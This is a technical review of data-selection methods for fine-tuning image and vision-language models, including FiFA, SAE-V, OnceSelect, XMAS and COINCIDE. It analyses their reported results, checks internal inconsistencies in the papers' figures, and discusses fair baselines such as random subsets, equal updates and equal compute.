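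This shortcut brings back some of the weakness of ranking examples one at a time, because the distance measures how unusual a prompt is in the pool, not how different it is from the prompts already in the subset. FiFA also uses the absolute value of the margin, so a pair gets a large margin even if the reward model scores the *rejected* image much higher, and FiFA can keep a mislabelled pair. In the BeeS experiments on text, training on pairs with the most negative external margins cut the win rate on UltraFeedback to 25.8%. The risk is probably smaller for FiFA, because its reward model was trained on the labels of the same pool and its scores should seldom contradict them strongly.

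Yang and colleagues applied FiFA to Pick-a-Pic v2, a pool of about 850,000 image pairs, and trained two versions of the Stable Diffusion image generator. The scores below come from two reward models, PickScore and HPSv2, on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts. FiFA also used PickScore to compute the margins for selecting pairs, so HPSv2 is the more independent measure.

| Model and training data | GPU-hours | PickScore | HPSv2 |
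|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, untrained | – | 20.82 | 26.26 |
| SD1.5, full pool | 56.2 | 21.19 | 26.37 |
| SD1.5, 5,000 pairs from FiFA | 13.6 | 21.64 | 26.95 |
| SDXL, untrained | – | 22.23 | 26.85 |
| SDXL, full pool | 1,760.4 | 22.73 | 27.32 |
| SDXL, 5,000 pairs from FiFA | 18.3 | 22.76 | 27.42 |

For SDXL, the larger model, the automatic scores are nearly the same for the subset and the full pool, but human judges saw a bigger difference. On 400 prompts, with three annotators for each, they preferred the FiFA model's images 54.8% of the time and the full-data model's 37.0%. The paper's claim that people preferred FiFA "17% more" comes from these figures.

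The paper also claims that FiFA uses less than 0.5% of the data and about 1% of the GPU-hours. By the paper's own figures, FiFA used 5,000 of 850,000 pairs, which is 0.59%. The 1% figure holds only for SDXL, and for SD1.5 FiFA used 24% of the GPU-hours.

Most of the saving in compute comes from training for fewer steps, and training on a random 5,000 pairs for the same 100 steps would take just as little. The full-data runs also used different training settings. For SDXL, the researchers compared their model with a publicly released checkpoint. For SD1.5, they trained the full-data model with a learning rate ten times lower and batches 16 times larger than in the FiFA run. These differences may partly explain the human preference for FiFA.

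Tests on SD1.5 give better evidence for the selector itself. FiFA did better than selecting pairs at random, by the reward of the winning image, or by DPO loss. Most of the gain came from the margin. Pairs with small margins gave the worst result, and selecting only by prompt quality or only by prompt diversity gave no particular benefit. Performance peaked at 5,000 pairs and fell with larger subsets, the opposite of what *LIONs* found for random text pairs. However, a larger FiFA subset has to include pairs with smaller margins and worse prompts, while enlarging a random sample doesn't change its average quality.

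Prompt quality matters more for safety. The researchers generated 200 images for each of three prompts, including "a woman standing", and three researchers labelled each image as harmful or not. Training on the full pool raised the share of harmful images by at least 30% for every prompt compared with the untrained model, while training on FiFA's subset lowered it. Filtering by margin can't provide this protection, because annotators can clearly prefer one harmful image to another.

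## Filtering preference pairs by the model's internal features

The filters in the previous section select preference pairs by scores, losses or gradients. A filter can also use the features that activate inside the model as it processes a pair. *SAE-V* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for pairs with images, favouring examples that activate features linking text to pictures. The paper reports "more than 110% performance with less than 50% data", compared with training on the full pool.

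### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a vector called a hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in the models used here. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the hidden state as a combination of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognizable subject.

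For a hidden state $h$, the autoencoder first computes an activation for every feature, $z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then tries to rebuild $h$ by adding up the features $f_k$, each multiplied by its activation. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\lVert h - \sum_k z_k f_k\Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_k |z_k|$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalizes large activations and pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

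Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the hidden state is (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild it exactly from the first two features, with activations of 3 and 4, or from the third feature alone, with an activation of 5. The second option has a lower penalty (5 instead of 7), so training favours a single feature for this combination.

Lou and colleagues trained autoencoders on the hidden states of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, and Chameleon-7B, which converts images into tokens and processes them in the same sequence as text. The training data came from Obelics, a collection of web documents with text and images. The autoencoders have 65,536 features for LLaVA-NeXT and 131,072 for Chameleon, but only about 30,000 ever activate.

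Training the autoencoder on images made a large difference for Chameleon. The version trained only on text activated almost 25,000 features on average, so its output was hardly sparse, and it did worse than setting every activation to zero. The version trained on Obelics, which includes images, activated about 50.

### From features to a ranking

The filter has three stages:

1. Run a sample of 1,000 examples through the model and the autoencoder. For each feature, collect the tokens on which its activation exceeds 1.
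2. Take the five text tokens and five image tokens that activate the feature most. Pair the strongest text token with the strongest image token, the second with the second, and so on. The average cosine similarity between the hidden states in each pair is the feature's weight.
3. Run the whole pool through the model and the autoencoder. A feature is active in an example if its activation exceeds 1 on at least one token. The example's score is the sum of the weights of its active features, and the filter keeps the examples with the highest scores.

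In symbols, the weight of feature $k$ and the score of example $d$ are

$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{t_i\cdot v_i}{\lVert t_i\rVert\,\lVert v_i\rVert}, \qquad s(d) = \sum_{k\,\in\,F(d)}\omega_k$$

where $t_i$ and $v_i$ are the hidden states of the $i$-th text and image tokens, $K$ is 5, and $F(d)$ is the set of active features. (The paper's own formula for an active feature multiplies two vectors of different lengths, which is impossible. The description above follows its algorithms for images, which compare the activation itself with the bound.)

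Lou and colleagues also tested two simpler filters that don't use the weights. One counts the active features in an example. The other, the co-occurrence filter, counts only features active on at least one text token and at least one image token in the same example.

### A small example

This example uses the photograph of the clock tower again, with three invented features that respond to clock faces, water and bulleted lists. To keep the arithmetic short, $K$ is 2 and the hidden states have two dimensions.

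For the clock feature, suppose the top text tokens have hidden states (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the top image tokens have (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The cosine similarities are 0.6 and 1.0, so the weight is 0.8. If the two image tokens swapped ranks, the similarities would be 0.8 and 0.96 and the weight would be 0.88, even though the tokens are the same.

In this example, the water feature has a weight of 0.6. The list feature responds only to text, so it has no image tokens to compare, and its weight presumably stays at the algorithm's starting value of 0. Each score in the table is for an answer together with the photograph.

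| Answer | Active on the image | Active on the text | Active features | Cosine score | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The clock reads 11:20" | clock | clock | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| "The clock reads 4:00" | clock | clock | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| A bulleted list about the clock | clock | clock, lists | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| "People are swimming in a lake" | clock | water | 2 | 1.4 | 0 |

The answer about the lake gets the highest cosine score, although it has nothing to do with the picture. The photograph activates the clock feature whatever the answer is, and the lake answer adds the water feature. The weight shows that water tokens in text and images are similar across the sample, but the filter never checks whether this photograph contains water. The co-occurrence filter does check this, and it ranks the lake answer last. None of the three filters can distinguish 11:20 from 4:00 here, because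 both answers activate the same features.

This example is unfavorable to the cosine filter, and real scores sum far more features. It is unclear how often false details raise the score in practice, but the problem follows from how the algorithm defines an active feature. An image usually takes hundreds of tokens, so the score may also depend more on how much the image contains than on the quality of the answers.

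The algorithm treats an example as one set of tokens and doesn't distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one. If that set includes both answers, swapping their labels doesn't change the score. The score therefore doesn't directly measure the margin or the chance that the label is wrong. *SparseRM* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find features that activate differently on chosen and rejected answers, so it does depend on the labels. It then trains a small network on those features to predict which answer people prefer. The resulting reward model could supply the margins that a filter such as BeeS needs.

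Length is another concern, because the cosine score is a sum. An example with 40 active features and an average weight of 0.2 scores 8, while one with 10 active features and an average weight of 0.5 scores 5. If most weights are positive, the filter tends to favour long answers and detailed pictures. Lou and colleagues don't compare their filter with selecting the longest answers, which would be a useful comparison because that method works surprisingly well for text-only instruction data. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to explain why it works.

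### The experiments

For the main experiments, Lou and colleagues ranked the 40,000 image-text pairs in Align-Anything and trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B with DPO on different shares of the ranked data. They compared the results with those from random subsets of the same size. The only test was LLaVA-Bench, in which a model judge rates answers relative to reference answers, so scores can exceed 100. They repeated the experiment with Chameleon-7B, first on Align-Anything and then on RLAIF-V.

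The table shows the results the paper highlights. The last column gives the implied full-data score, which is each score divided by its reported percentage.

| Model | Pool | Filter | Budget | Score | Reported relative performance | Implied full-data score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Align-Anything | Co-occurrence | 50% | 108.17 | 115% | 94.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Align-Anything | Cosine | 20% | 104.20 | 108% | 96.5 |
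| Chameleon-7B | Align-Anything | Cosine | 70% | 52.13 | 120% | 43.4 |
| Chameleon-7B | RLAIF-V | Cosine | 10% | 54.23 | 125% | 43.4 |

The comparison with random subsets is the best evidence for the method. On LLaVA-NeXT, the cosine filter beat random selection at every budget. On Chameleon, the cosine and co-occurrence filters beat it at almost every budget with Align-Anything and at most budgets with RLAIF-V. Every run made three passes over its data, so a selected subset and a random subset of the same size got the same number of updates. Training for fewer steps therefore can't explain the advantage over random selection, though it could explain the advantage over the full pool. The paper's text and tables don't give the random subsets' scores, so they don't show how many points the filters added over random selection.

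Results at different budgets are also not fully independent. The top 20% of a ranking is part of the top 30%, so a subset that happens to do well can help at several budgets. With Chameleon on Align-Anything, the gap between the filters and random selection was largest at budgets of 50% to 70%, where the selected and random subsets share many of their examples. At 70%, they have on average 70% of their examples in common, so the remaining 30% must account for the whole gap, unless part of it is due to chance.

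The effect of data quantity differed between the two pools. With Align-Anything, Chameleon improved as the share of data grew, and the filters made little difference when that share was small. It did best on RLAIF-V with 10% of the pool. The difference may be because RLAIF-V contains more redundant pairs, but Lou and colleagues don't test this.

### Whether the cosine weights matter

The cosine weights are the filter's main new idea, but the co-occurrence filter, which doesn't use them, scored highest on LLaVA-NeXT. Even the filter that only counts active features generally beat random selection. The cosine filter was the most consistent of the three, so it could be the better choice for someone who can't test many budgets.

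Lou and colleagues also adapted IFD, the difficulty score for text instructions, to multimodal data. Its results were similar to the cosine filter's, with a slightly higher best score. Since IFD is based on a different idea, this makes it harder to attribute the gains to links between text and images.

Lou and colleagues argue that their filter is more practical because IFD requires training an extra model, while SAE-V uses the vision-language model itself. But SAE-V also needs a trained autoencoder. With 65,536 features and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, its encoder and decoder have about 537 million weights in total. Training an autoencoder is worthwhile if people reuse it on many datasets, and the researchers have released theirs. For filtering a single dataset, the advantage over IFD is less clear.

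Two other experiments support the score indirectly. In the first, the features determined which patches of an image to keep, and the model then classified what remained. With only a quarter of the patches, the cosine method kept accuracy close to 70%, far higher than with random patches. Counting active features and adding up their activations did about as well. The co-occurrence method did worse, although it later gave the best result in preference training. So the features identify informative parts of an image, but success at this task doesn't predict which filter will select the best training pairs. The patch version of the cosine method also requires a feature to be active on both text and image, unlike the version that ranks training data.

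In the second experiment, Lou and colleagues computed an average cosine weight for each model they had trained, and it correlated with the model's LLaVA-Bench score at 0.84. This correlation is strong, but it describes the trained models rather than the pairs they trained on. The models also differ in how much data they saw, which could affect both the cosine weight and the score. The researchers acknowledge that they don't have a full theory of how these similarities relate to performance.

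### Checking the headline claim

Only one of the four highlighted results, the one with 10% of RLAIF-V, literally meets the claim of "more than 110% performance with less than 50% data". The 115% result uses exactly half the pool, the 108% result is below 110%, and the 120% result uses too much data. The paper's introduction makes a looser claim, "50% less data", which the 115% result also supports.

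The percentages are also inconsistent with each other. Both LLaVA-NeXT results come from the same model, pool and test, so they should have the same full-data score. But the implied full-data score is 94.1 for one result (108.17 / 1.15) and 96.5 for the other (104.20 / 1.08). Rounding can't explain the difference, because a percentage that rounds to 115% would put the full-data score between 93.7 and 94.5, and one that rounds to 108% would put it between 96.0 and 96.9.

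The choice between these two scores changes whether the 20% subset supports the claim:

| If the full-data score is | 50% subset | 20% subset |
|---|---|---|
| 94.1 | 115% | 111% |
| 96.5 | 112% | 108% |

The cosine filter satisfies the headline claim on LLaVA-NeXT if the full-data score is 94.1, but not if it is 96.5. The paper's text and tables don't give that score, so readers can't tell from its printed numbers whether the claim holds. Both selected subsets beat the full pool under either score.

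The two Chameleon percentages come from different pools, yet both imply a full-data score of 43.4. This may be a coincidence, or the researchers may have divided the RLAIF-V result by the full-data score from Align-Anything. In that case, the 125% would compare training on a tenth of one pool with training on all of another, and the only result that literally fits the headline would no longer support it. Reporting the full-data score for each pool would resolve this.

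Percentages also make Chameleon's gains look larger because it starts from a lower score. An 8.7-point improvement over the full pool is 20% for Chameleon but would be only about 9% for LLaVA-NeXT.

### The untrained model and the choice of budget

The paper also doesn't give a score for either untrained model, so readers can't calculate how much each subset improved the model or what share of the full-data gain it recovered. Lou and colleagues write only that training improved LLaVA-NeXT "in most cases", which suggests that some runs didn't. They say they used Chameleon for RLAIF-V because most datasets don't improve LLaVA-NeXT any further. The gain from the full pool may therefore be small. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, DPO lowered the LLaVA-Bench score of the older LLaVA-1.5-7B.

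If training on the full data raised the score only slightly, the share of that gain recovered by the subset would depend heavily on which full-data score is right. For example, with an untrained LLaVA-NeXT score of 93.0 (an invented figure), the 20% subset's gain would be 3.2 times the full-data gain if the full-data score is 96.5, and about ten times if it is 94.1.

Lou and colleagues don't report repeated runs either, so we don't know how much the scores vary by chance. LLaVA-Bench is a short test (84 items, according to Wu and colleagues), and a judge's ratings can add noise. Gains of 8 to 14 points over the full pool are probably too large to be due to chance alone, but smaller differences between the filters are hard to interpret.

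The highlighted results are also the best of many, because the researchers trained models with several filters at a range of budgets and reported the highest scores on the test they had used to compare them. If ten runs would each score 96 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between repeats, the best of the ten would still score about 99 on average. Comparing a filter with random selection at the same budget avoids much of this problem, unless that budget is the one where the filter happened to do best.

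The best budgets were 50%, 20%, 70% and 10%, so the results don't provide a rule for choosing one in advance. Someone with a new pool would have to train at several budgets and compare them, which could easily take more compute than training once on everything.

### How stable the features are

The reliability of a feature-based ranking depends on the autoencoder used to produce it. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data with different random seeds and found that they learned substantially different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) discusses this result and evidence that the features still span similar spaces. The SAE-V score adds up many features, so two autoencoders with different dictionaries could still rank examples similarly. The published experiments don't establish whether they do, because the settings released with *SAE-V* list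 only one seed.

The fixed activation bound may be another source of instability. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that many features of text-only models failed to activate when the text that had activated them was shortened. Excluding these features and very rare ones removed 51% of the dictionary in one family of autoencoders with about 65,000 features, the same size as the one for LLaVA-NeXT. If SAE-V features behave similarly, small changes in an answer could change which features count as active.

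It is also uncertain how many features respond to both text and images. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that nearly half of the features in the autoencoders it studied didn't activate on visual inputs. Such features would add nothing to the cosine score. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which images and captions activated separate sets of features in models that place both in a shared space. More features responded to both in a different type of autoencoder, which extracts features one step at a time. Those experiments used one vector for a whole image or caption, so the problem may be milder for the token-level hidden states in SAE-V.

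### Later work on selecting data by features

No one appears to have independently repeated the SAE-V experiments on image preference pairs. Later selectors mostly use sparse features to choose examples that cover a data pool, instead of adding up the features' weights. For example, *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) describes a selector that uses features from an autoencoder trained on CLIP's image vectors. The selector uses these features to distinguish common properties of the data from rare ones, so that it can cover the common ones and still include unusual examples.

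*H-MSAE* (2026) applies a similar idea to text conversations, with features at several levels of detail. Its selector rewards coverage of many features, considers quality and limits the effect of length, which the SAE-V score doesn't do. The paper also stresses the need for strong random baselines, because complex selectors don't always beat random selection on larger pools.

The most direct test of whether the features themselves help comes from image classification. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compared sparse features with the ordinary vectors of DINO, an image network, using the same selection rule for both. The rule, K-Center, repeatedly picks the example farthest from those already chosen. The results below are for 10% of NABirds, a dataset of bird photographs.

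| Selection from NABirds, 10% budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| K-Center with DINO vectors | 31.6% |
| K-Center with sparse features | 32.7% |
| Random | 35.6% |
| The paper's own selection rule with sparse features | about 43% |

Switching K-Center to sparse features added only 1.1 points and left it below random selection. Changing the selection rule added another 10.2 points. Sparse features improved K-Center in five of six settings, so they seem useful, but the selection rule mattered much more here. The same may be true of preference pairs, where the simple co-occurrence count gave a higher peak on LLaVA-NeXT than the cosine weights.

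## Setting up a fair comparison

A model trained on a selected subset can score well even if the selection didn't help. The starting model may already have been good at the tests, any subset of that size may have done as well, or the selected answers may simply be longer. Testing each explanation requires a separate run. The runs must also use the same training recipe, which is hard to arrange when one dataset is several times larger than another.

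### What each baseline rules out

| Extra run | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | Training did nothing, or did harm |
| Random subset of the same size | Any subset of that size would do |
| Subset with the longest answers | The gain comes only from more text |
| Full pool | Discarding examples lost something |

The score before training matters most when the starting model already follows instructions well. *OnceSelect* (Dong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on LLaVA-625K, which is LLaVA-665K without its text-only conversations. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, the model scored 69.1 after training on the full pool, 70.4 with a random 15% and 84.2 with the selected 15%. The two subsets were the same size, so using less data doesn't by itself explain the gain. But the paper, like the one on ScalSelect, doesn't report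 the model's score before training. If that score was 60, training on the selected data improved the model's text reading. If it was 88, all three datasets lowered the score, the selected one by the least, and not training would have been best for this skill.

Researchers should draw the random subset from the same examples the selector could choose from. VisNec's rule, for example, discards every text-only conversation, and these make up about 6% of LLaVA-665K. Part of its lead over a random draw from the whole pool could come from dropping these conversations, which requires no scoring. A random draw from the image examples alone would test this. Dong, Pu and colleagues avoid the problem by removing text-only examples before any run, including the one on the full data. Researchers should also draw several random subsets rather than one, because some perform better than others by chance.

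The longest-answers baseline is easy to add, and its result is hard to predict. In *OnceSelect*, the version that ranks examples by the length of instruction and answer reached only 84.4% of full-data performance, compared with 95.7% for a random subset. On AI2D, a test on science diagrams, it scored 37.4 and the random subset scored 50.8. Selecting longer examples didn't help on these tests, but most of them ask for a yes, a no or a letter. The result could be different when a judge grades long descriptions, so the baseline needs to be run on the same tests as the selector.

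A poor result for the longest examples also doesn't rule out a smaller effect of length. Some examples in LLaVA-665K contain many more questions than others, so two subsets of the same size can contain very different amounts of text. If 93,692 selected examples average 250 answer tokens and the random ones average 150 (invented figures), the model trains on 23 million answer tokens in one run and 14 million in the other. A random subset with the same length distribution as the selected one would be a more direct control.

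Comparison with a full-data run shows whether discarding examples hurt performance, but only if the same people train both models with the same recipe. Dong, Cai and colleagues, who developed VisNec, report full-data scores of 63.0 on GQA and 1476.9 on MME. The ICONS paper reports the same two scores, so one paper may have reused an earlier run. If so, any difference in software between the two groups affects every percentage calculated from that run.

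### OnceSelect and its controls

*OnceSelect* is a useful example because its appendix states what each baseline is for and what the runs share. The researchers wanted a selector that they could train once and then apply to other pools and models without retraining it. It works as follows:

1. CLIP turns the image and the instruction into vectors, and k-means sorts the joined vectors into 128 clusters. The answer plays no part, so the selector can't detect a wrong one.
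2. The 3% of examples nearest the centre of each cluster become training data for a small classifier, which learns to predict an example's cluster.
3. The researchers keep the version of the classifier whose accuracy on held-out examples, averaged over clusters, is closest to 60%.
4. The classifier processes the whole pool. Within each cluster, the examples it is least confident about become candidates, twice as many as the budget needs.
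5. A random draw picks half of the candidates, favouring examples that have low confidence and differ from one another.

The draw in the last step uses a determinantal point process. For two examples with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the chance of picking both is proportional to

$$w_1 w_2\,(1 - s^2), \qquad s = \frac{1 + \cos(u_1, u_2)}{2}$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their vectors and the weights are higher for lower confidence. If the cosine similarity is 0.9, $s$ is 0.95 and the last factor is about 0.10. If the similarity is 0.2, the factor is 0.64, so a dissimilar pair with the same weights is more than six times as likely. Large clusters get proportionally more places, so the subset keeps roughly the pool's mix of subjects, unlike an equal draw from every cluster.

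With 15% of LLaVA-625K, OnceSelect reached 99.2% of full-data performance, averaged over nine scores. Without retraining, the same classifier selected a subset of Vision-Flan that reached 103.4%, compared with 98.8% for a random subset. On LRV-Sub, a pool of 181,000 examples that includes instructions about things missing from the image, it reached 102.5%, compared with 93.1% for a random subset. When trained on the LLaVA-625K subset, two sizes of Qwen3-VL reached 106.7% and 105.7%, and InternVL3-8B reached 99.9%, while random subsets gave between 97.1% and 98.0%.

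According to the stated protocol, the compared runs use the same starting weights, optimizer, settings, random seed and evaluation code. The researchers don't rewrite any selected examples, and if another method's published subset has a different size, they report that size. These are good controls, but a shared seed fixes the order of examples only when the dataset is the same. Different subsets produce different batches even with the same seed, so chance still affects the comparison by an unknown amount.

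The results may partly reflect chance. Selecting 15% of the data with 128 clusters gave 99.2%, but selecting 20% gave 98.2%, and using 64 or 256 clusters gave 97.3% and 97.2%. Reversing the main idea by choosing high-confidence examples still gave 97.4%, which is 1.7 points above random selection. About half of the 3.5-point lead over random selection therefore doesn't depend on preferring low confidence. Without the cognition part of MME, the lead over COINCIDE shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.6, though the lead over random selection is still 3.0.

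### Fewer examples also mean fewer updates

Dong, Pu and colleagues train for one epoch (one pass over the data) in batches of 128. Training on all 624,610 examples takes 4,880 weight updates, while training on the selected 93,692 takes 732. The two models therefore differ in how long they trained as well as in their data. Researchers can handle this in three reasonable ways, which can lead to different conclusions.

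**Equal epochs.** The model trains for one pass over each dataset, whatever its size. Naharas and colleagues do this for every subset size, as do both papers by Dong and colleagues. This measures how much performance remains after cutting data and training time together, which is useful to know in practice. Smaller subsets get fewer updates, which hurts them if the model needs more updates to learn from them, but helps them if long training damages the starting model.

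**Equal updates.** The model also trains on the subset for 4,880 updates, or about 6.7 passes. Suppose the full pool scores 66 and a selected 15% scores 64 after one pass each. If the subset reaches 66 after 6.7 passes, the discarded examples weren't necessary and the one-pass run was too short. If it drops to 62, the model has probably started to memorize the answers. Repetition can also change which selector wins, because the model may still be learning from a varied subset on the fifth pass after it has stopped learning from a repetitive one. The random subset needs the same number of passes, or the selected one gets an unfair advantage.

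Researchers can also equalize updates by stopping the full-data run after 732 updates. A single shuffled pass stopped there covers a random 15% of the pool, so if the learning-rate schedule is shortened to match, this is equivalent to training on a random subset. If a selected subset and a random subset both beat the full pool after one pass each, shorter training probably explains much of the gain.

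A comparison at **equal total compute** counts the compute spent on selection and gives the random baseline the same total. This is the right design for someone who wants the best model from a fixed amount of compute. It most disadvantages selectors that train a proxy model, as the XMAS figures below show.

The learning rate raises a similar problem. Most of these studies use the official LLaVA settings, which suit a run over the whole instruction mixture. A run with 732 updates may need a higher learning rate to make the same progress. The scores below are invented.

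| Learning rate | Full pool | Random 15% | Selected 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 64.5 |
| 0.0004 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

At the learning rate that suits the full pool, the selector beats random selection by 1.5 points. When each dataset gets its own best rate, the lead disappears. The selected examples had only made faster progress at a rate that was too low for both subsets. The rate can also be too high for a model that already follows instructions well. The full pool's 4,880 updates may then do more damage than a subset's 732, which makes every subset look better than the full pool.

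The fair approach is to try the same few learning rates for every dataset and choose among them with validation data. If that takes too much compute, it matters most to tune the random subset as carefully as the selected one. Tuning only the selected subset would credit the selector with an improvement that tuning might have produced on any subset.

### Counting the cost of selection

Naharas and colleagues found that selecting half of LLaVA-665K with XMAS and training on it took 0.84 times as long as training on the full dataset. Training on half the data should take about 0.50 of the full training time, so selection took about 0.34. Selection time barely depends on the subset's size, because the proxy uses the whole pool regardless.

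The researchers report that COINCIDE saves no time. It extracts features faster than XMAS, but could discard only 10% of the pool before performance fell below that of full training. Selecting the data and training on the remaining 90% was 1.1 times slower than a full run. The researchers used the layers published with COINCIDE and didn't count the time needed to find them, so applying the method to a new proxy could take longer.

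The 10% figure depends on requiring 100% of full-data performance. Slides by Naharas and colleagues for ICML 2026 show that, by that standard, XMAS can drop 50% of the pool and random selection can drop nothing. But a random half of the pool reached 99.2%, so a 99% threshold would let random selection drop 50% of the data, while XMAS could drop 70%.

The published scores also allow a rough comparison at equal total compute. The last column of the table estimates how random selection would score if it had the same total time as XMAS and used it to train on a larger random subset. No one ran these larger subsets, so the scores are linear interpolations between the budgets that Naharas and colleagues tested.

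| XMAS budget | Total time (full run = 1) | XMAS | Random, same size | Random, same total time (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 95.4% | 93.5% | 98.7% |
| 20% | 0.54 | 97.1% | 96.3% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 0.64 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 0.84 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.7% |

XMAS beats random selection at every budget when the subsets are the same size. When total time is equal, random selection is clearly better at 10% and 20%, and the difference is very small at 30% and 50%. Someone training a single model on this pool would do better to take a larger random sample than to select a small subset with XMAS.

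By the same estimate, if several models train on the same 10% subset, XMAS breaks even with random selection on compute at about five models and does better with more than five. A larger target model also helps, because the small proxy then takes a smaller fraction of the compute for a full run.

Papers disagree on how much compute selection takes. Dong, Cai and colleagues measured 36.0 GPU-hours for selection with XMAS and 55.5 with COINCIDE on LLaVA-665K, where a full run took 76.0. COINCIDE's selection therefore took 73% as long as a full run. Sun and colleagues found the reverse order on 100,000 examples from The Cauldron, with 18.9 GPU-hours for XMAS and 12.7 for COINCIDE. The reason is unclear, but the result may depend on how each group trained the proxy and which steps it counted.

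A useful report on selection gives the compute it used, including proxy training and scoring, as a share of a full run on the same hardware, and also lists any fees. PreSel, a selector from 2025, appears to use slightly less compute than VisNec, at 20 GPU-hours against 23 including training, but it also requires paid calls to a commercial model.

If selection takes little enough compute, comparing subsets at equal size is nearly the same as comparing them at equal total compute. Dong, Pu and colleagues report that training the OnceSelect classifier and selecting from LLaVA-625K took 0.68 GPU-hours on one A6000, and that selecting from it again took 0.18. It is unclear whether these figures include running CLIP on all the images. Even if they don't, the total should be far less than the compute needed to train a proxy.

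### How often selectors beat a random subset

Naharas and colleagues tested nine earlier selectors at four budgets on LLaVA-665K and three budgets on Vision-Flan. None beat random selection at every budget. Together they beat it in 14 of 63 comparisons, by at most 1.4 points. Self-Filter and SemDeDup, which removes near-duplicates, never beat it. COINCIDE did best of the nine, beating random selection in four of seven comparisons, with an average lead of about 0.3 points. XMAS beat it in all seven, with an average lead of 1.9 points.

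Two of the nine selectors, one based on perplexity and the other on how much an example's loss falls during training, first fine-tune the target model on the full pool, so their wins wouldn't save any training either.

The result is striking, but the heading on one of the slides, "Nothing Beats Picking at Random", overstates it. The nine selectors don't include ICONS, which beat random selection by 2.8 points in its own paper. Winning at every budget is also a strict requirement when each result comes from one run. Suppose a selector is truly better by 0.5 points, and chance moves each difference by a standard deviation of 1 point. It would win a single comparison 69% of the time, but all seven only about 8% of the time. The table is therefore good evidence that the earlier selectors have small or inconsistent advantages, but not that each of them is useless.

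XMAS doesn't always beat random selection when other researchers test it. Sun and colleagues trained on 20% of their sample from The Cauldron and got 88.0% of full-data performance with random selection, 87.0% with XMAS and 86.6% with COINCIDE. In the VisNec paper, XMAS beat random selection by 3.1 points on LLaVA-665K but by only 0.2 on Vision-Flan.

### The same two baselines in different papers

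Random selection and COINCIDE appear in many papers, so differences in their scores across papers show how far results from different groups are comparable. All rows below give average relative performance for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Lee and colleagues developed COINCIDE.

| Source | Pool | Budget | Random | COINCIDE | COINCIDE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naharas and colleagues | LLaVA-665K | 10% | 93.5% | 94.1% | 0.6 |
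| Dong, Cai and colleagues | LLaVA-665K | 15% | 94.2% | 95.8% | 1.6 |
| Dong, Pu and colleagues | LLaVA-625K | 15% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 1.3 |
| Naharas and colleagues | LLaVA-665K | 20% | 96.3% | 96.6% | 0.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | LLaVA-665K | 20% | 95.8% | 97.4% | 1.6 |
| Naharas and colleagues | Vision-Flan | 15% | 98.4% | 98.3% | −0.1 |
| Dong, Cai and colleagues | Vision-Flan | 15% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 0.4 |
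| Sun and colleagues | Vision-Flan | 15% | 93.8% | 98.4% | 4.6 |
| Dong, Pu and colleagues | Vision-Flan | 15% | 98.8% | not reported | – |
| Lee and colleagues | Vision-Flan | 17% | 94.2% | 101.0% | 6.8 |

The LLaVA results agree fairly well, with COINCIDE leading in every row by 0.3 to 1.6 points. On Vision-Flan, its lead ranges from zero to almost seven points and is largest in the paper that introduced COINCIDE.

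The choice of tests explains much of this. Sun and colleagues include six tests that neither Naharas and colleagues nor the VisNec paper uses: AI2D, ChartQA, DocVQA, InfoVQA, MMStar and OCRBench. Four of these involve reading text in charts, documents or other images. The six account for 3.8 points of COINCIDE's 4.6-point lead over random selection. On the other seven scores, its lead averages 1.5 points.

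The full-data score also differs between papers, and a low one raises the percentage for every subset compared with it. After training on all of Vision-Flan, the model scored 55.6 on ScienceQA in the VisNec paper and 61.4 in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The VisNec paper's random subset scored 62.1, which is 112% of that paper's full-data score but would be only 101% of Sun and colleagues' score.

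Results also vary by chance, both in which examples are drawn at random and in training. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on Vision-Flan, the result for random selection fell from 95.3% with 10% of the data to 93.8% with 15%, and the extra examples are unlikely to have caused all of that drop.

Baselines with the same name may also differ in practice. In *OnceSelect*, selecting examples of medium perplexity gave 80.9% with 15% of the data. Naharas and colleagues got 92.4% with 10% of the data and 95.4% with 20% from the same kind of baseline. Different tests could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

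Papers that report similar scores may not have measured them independently. Wu, Mao and colleagues report 95.7% for random selection and 96.9% for COINCIDE with 16% of LLaVA-625K, almost the same as in *OnceSelect*. But both papers give identical MME cognition scores for the full-data model (278.6) and for the ScalSelect subset (308.6), so they probably share some runs. *OnceSelect* and the VisNec paper also have four identical scores for the full-data model on Vision-Flan and four for the random subset.

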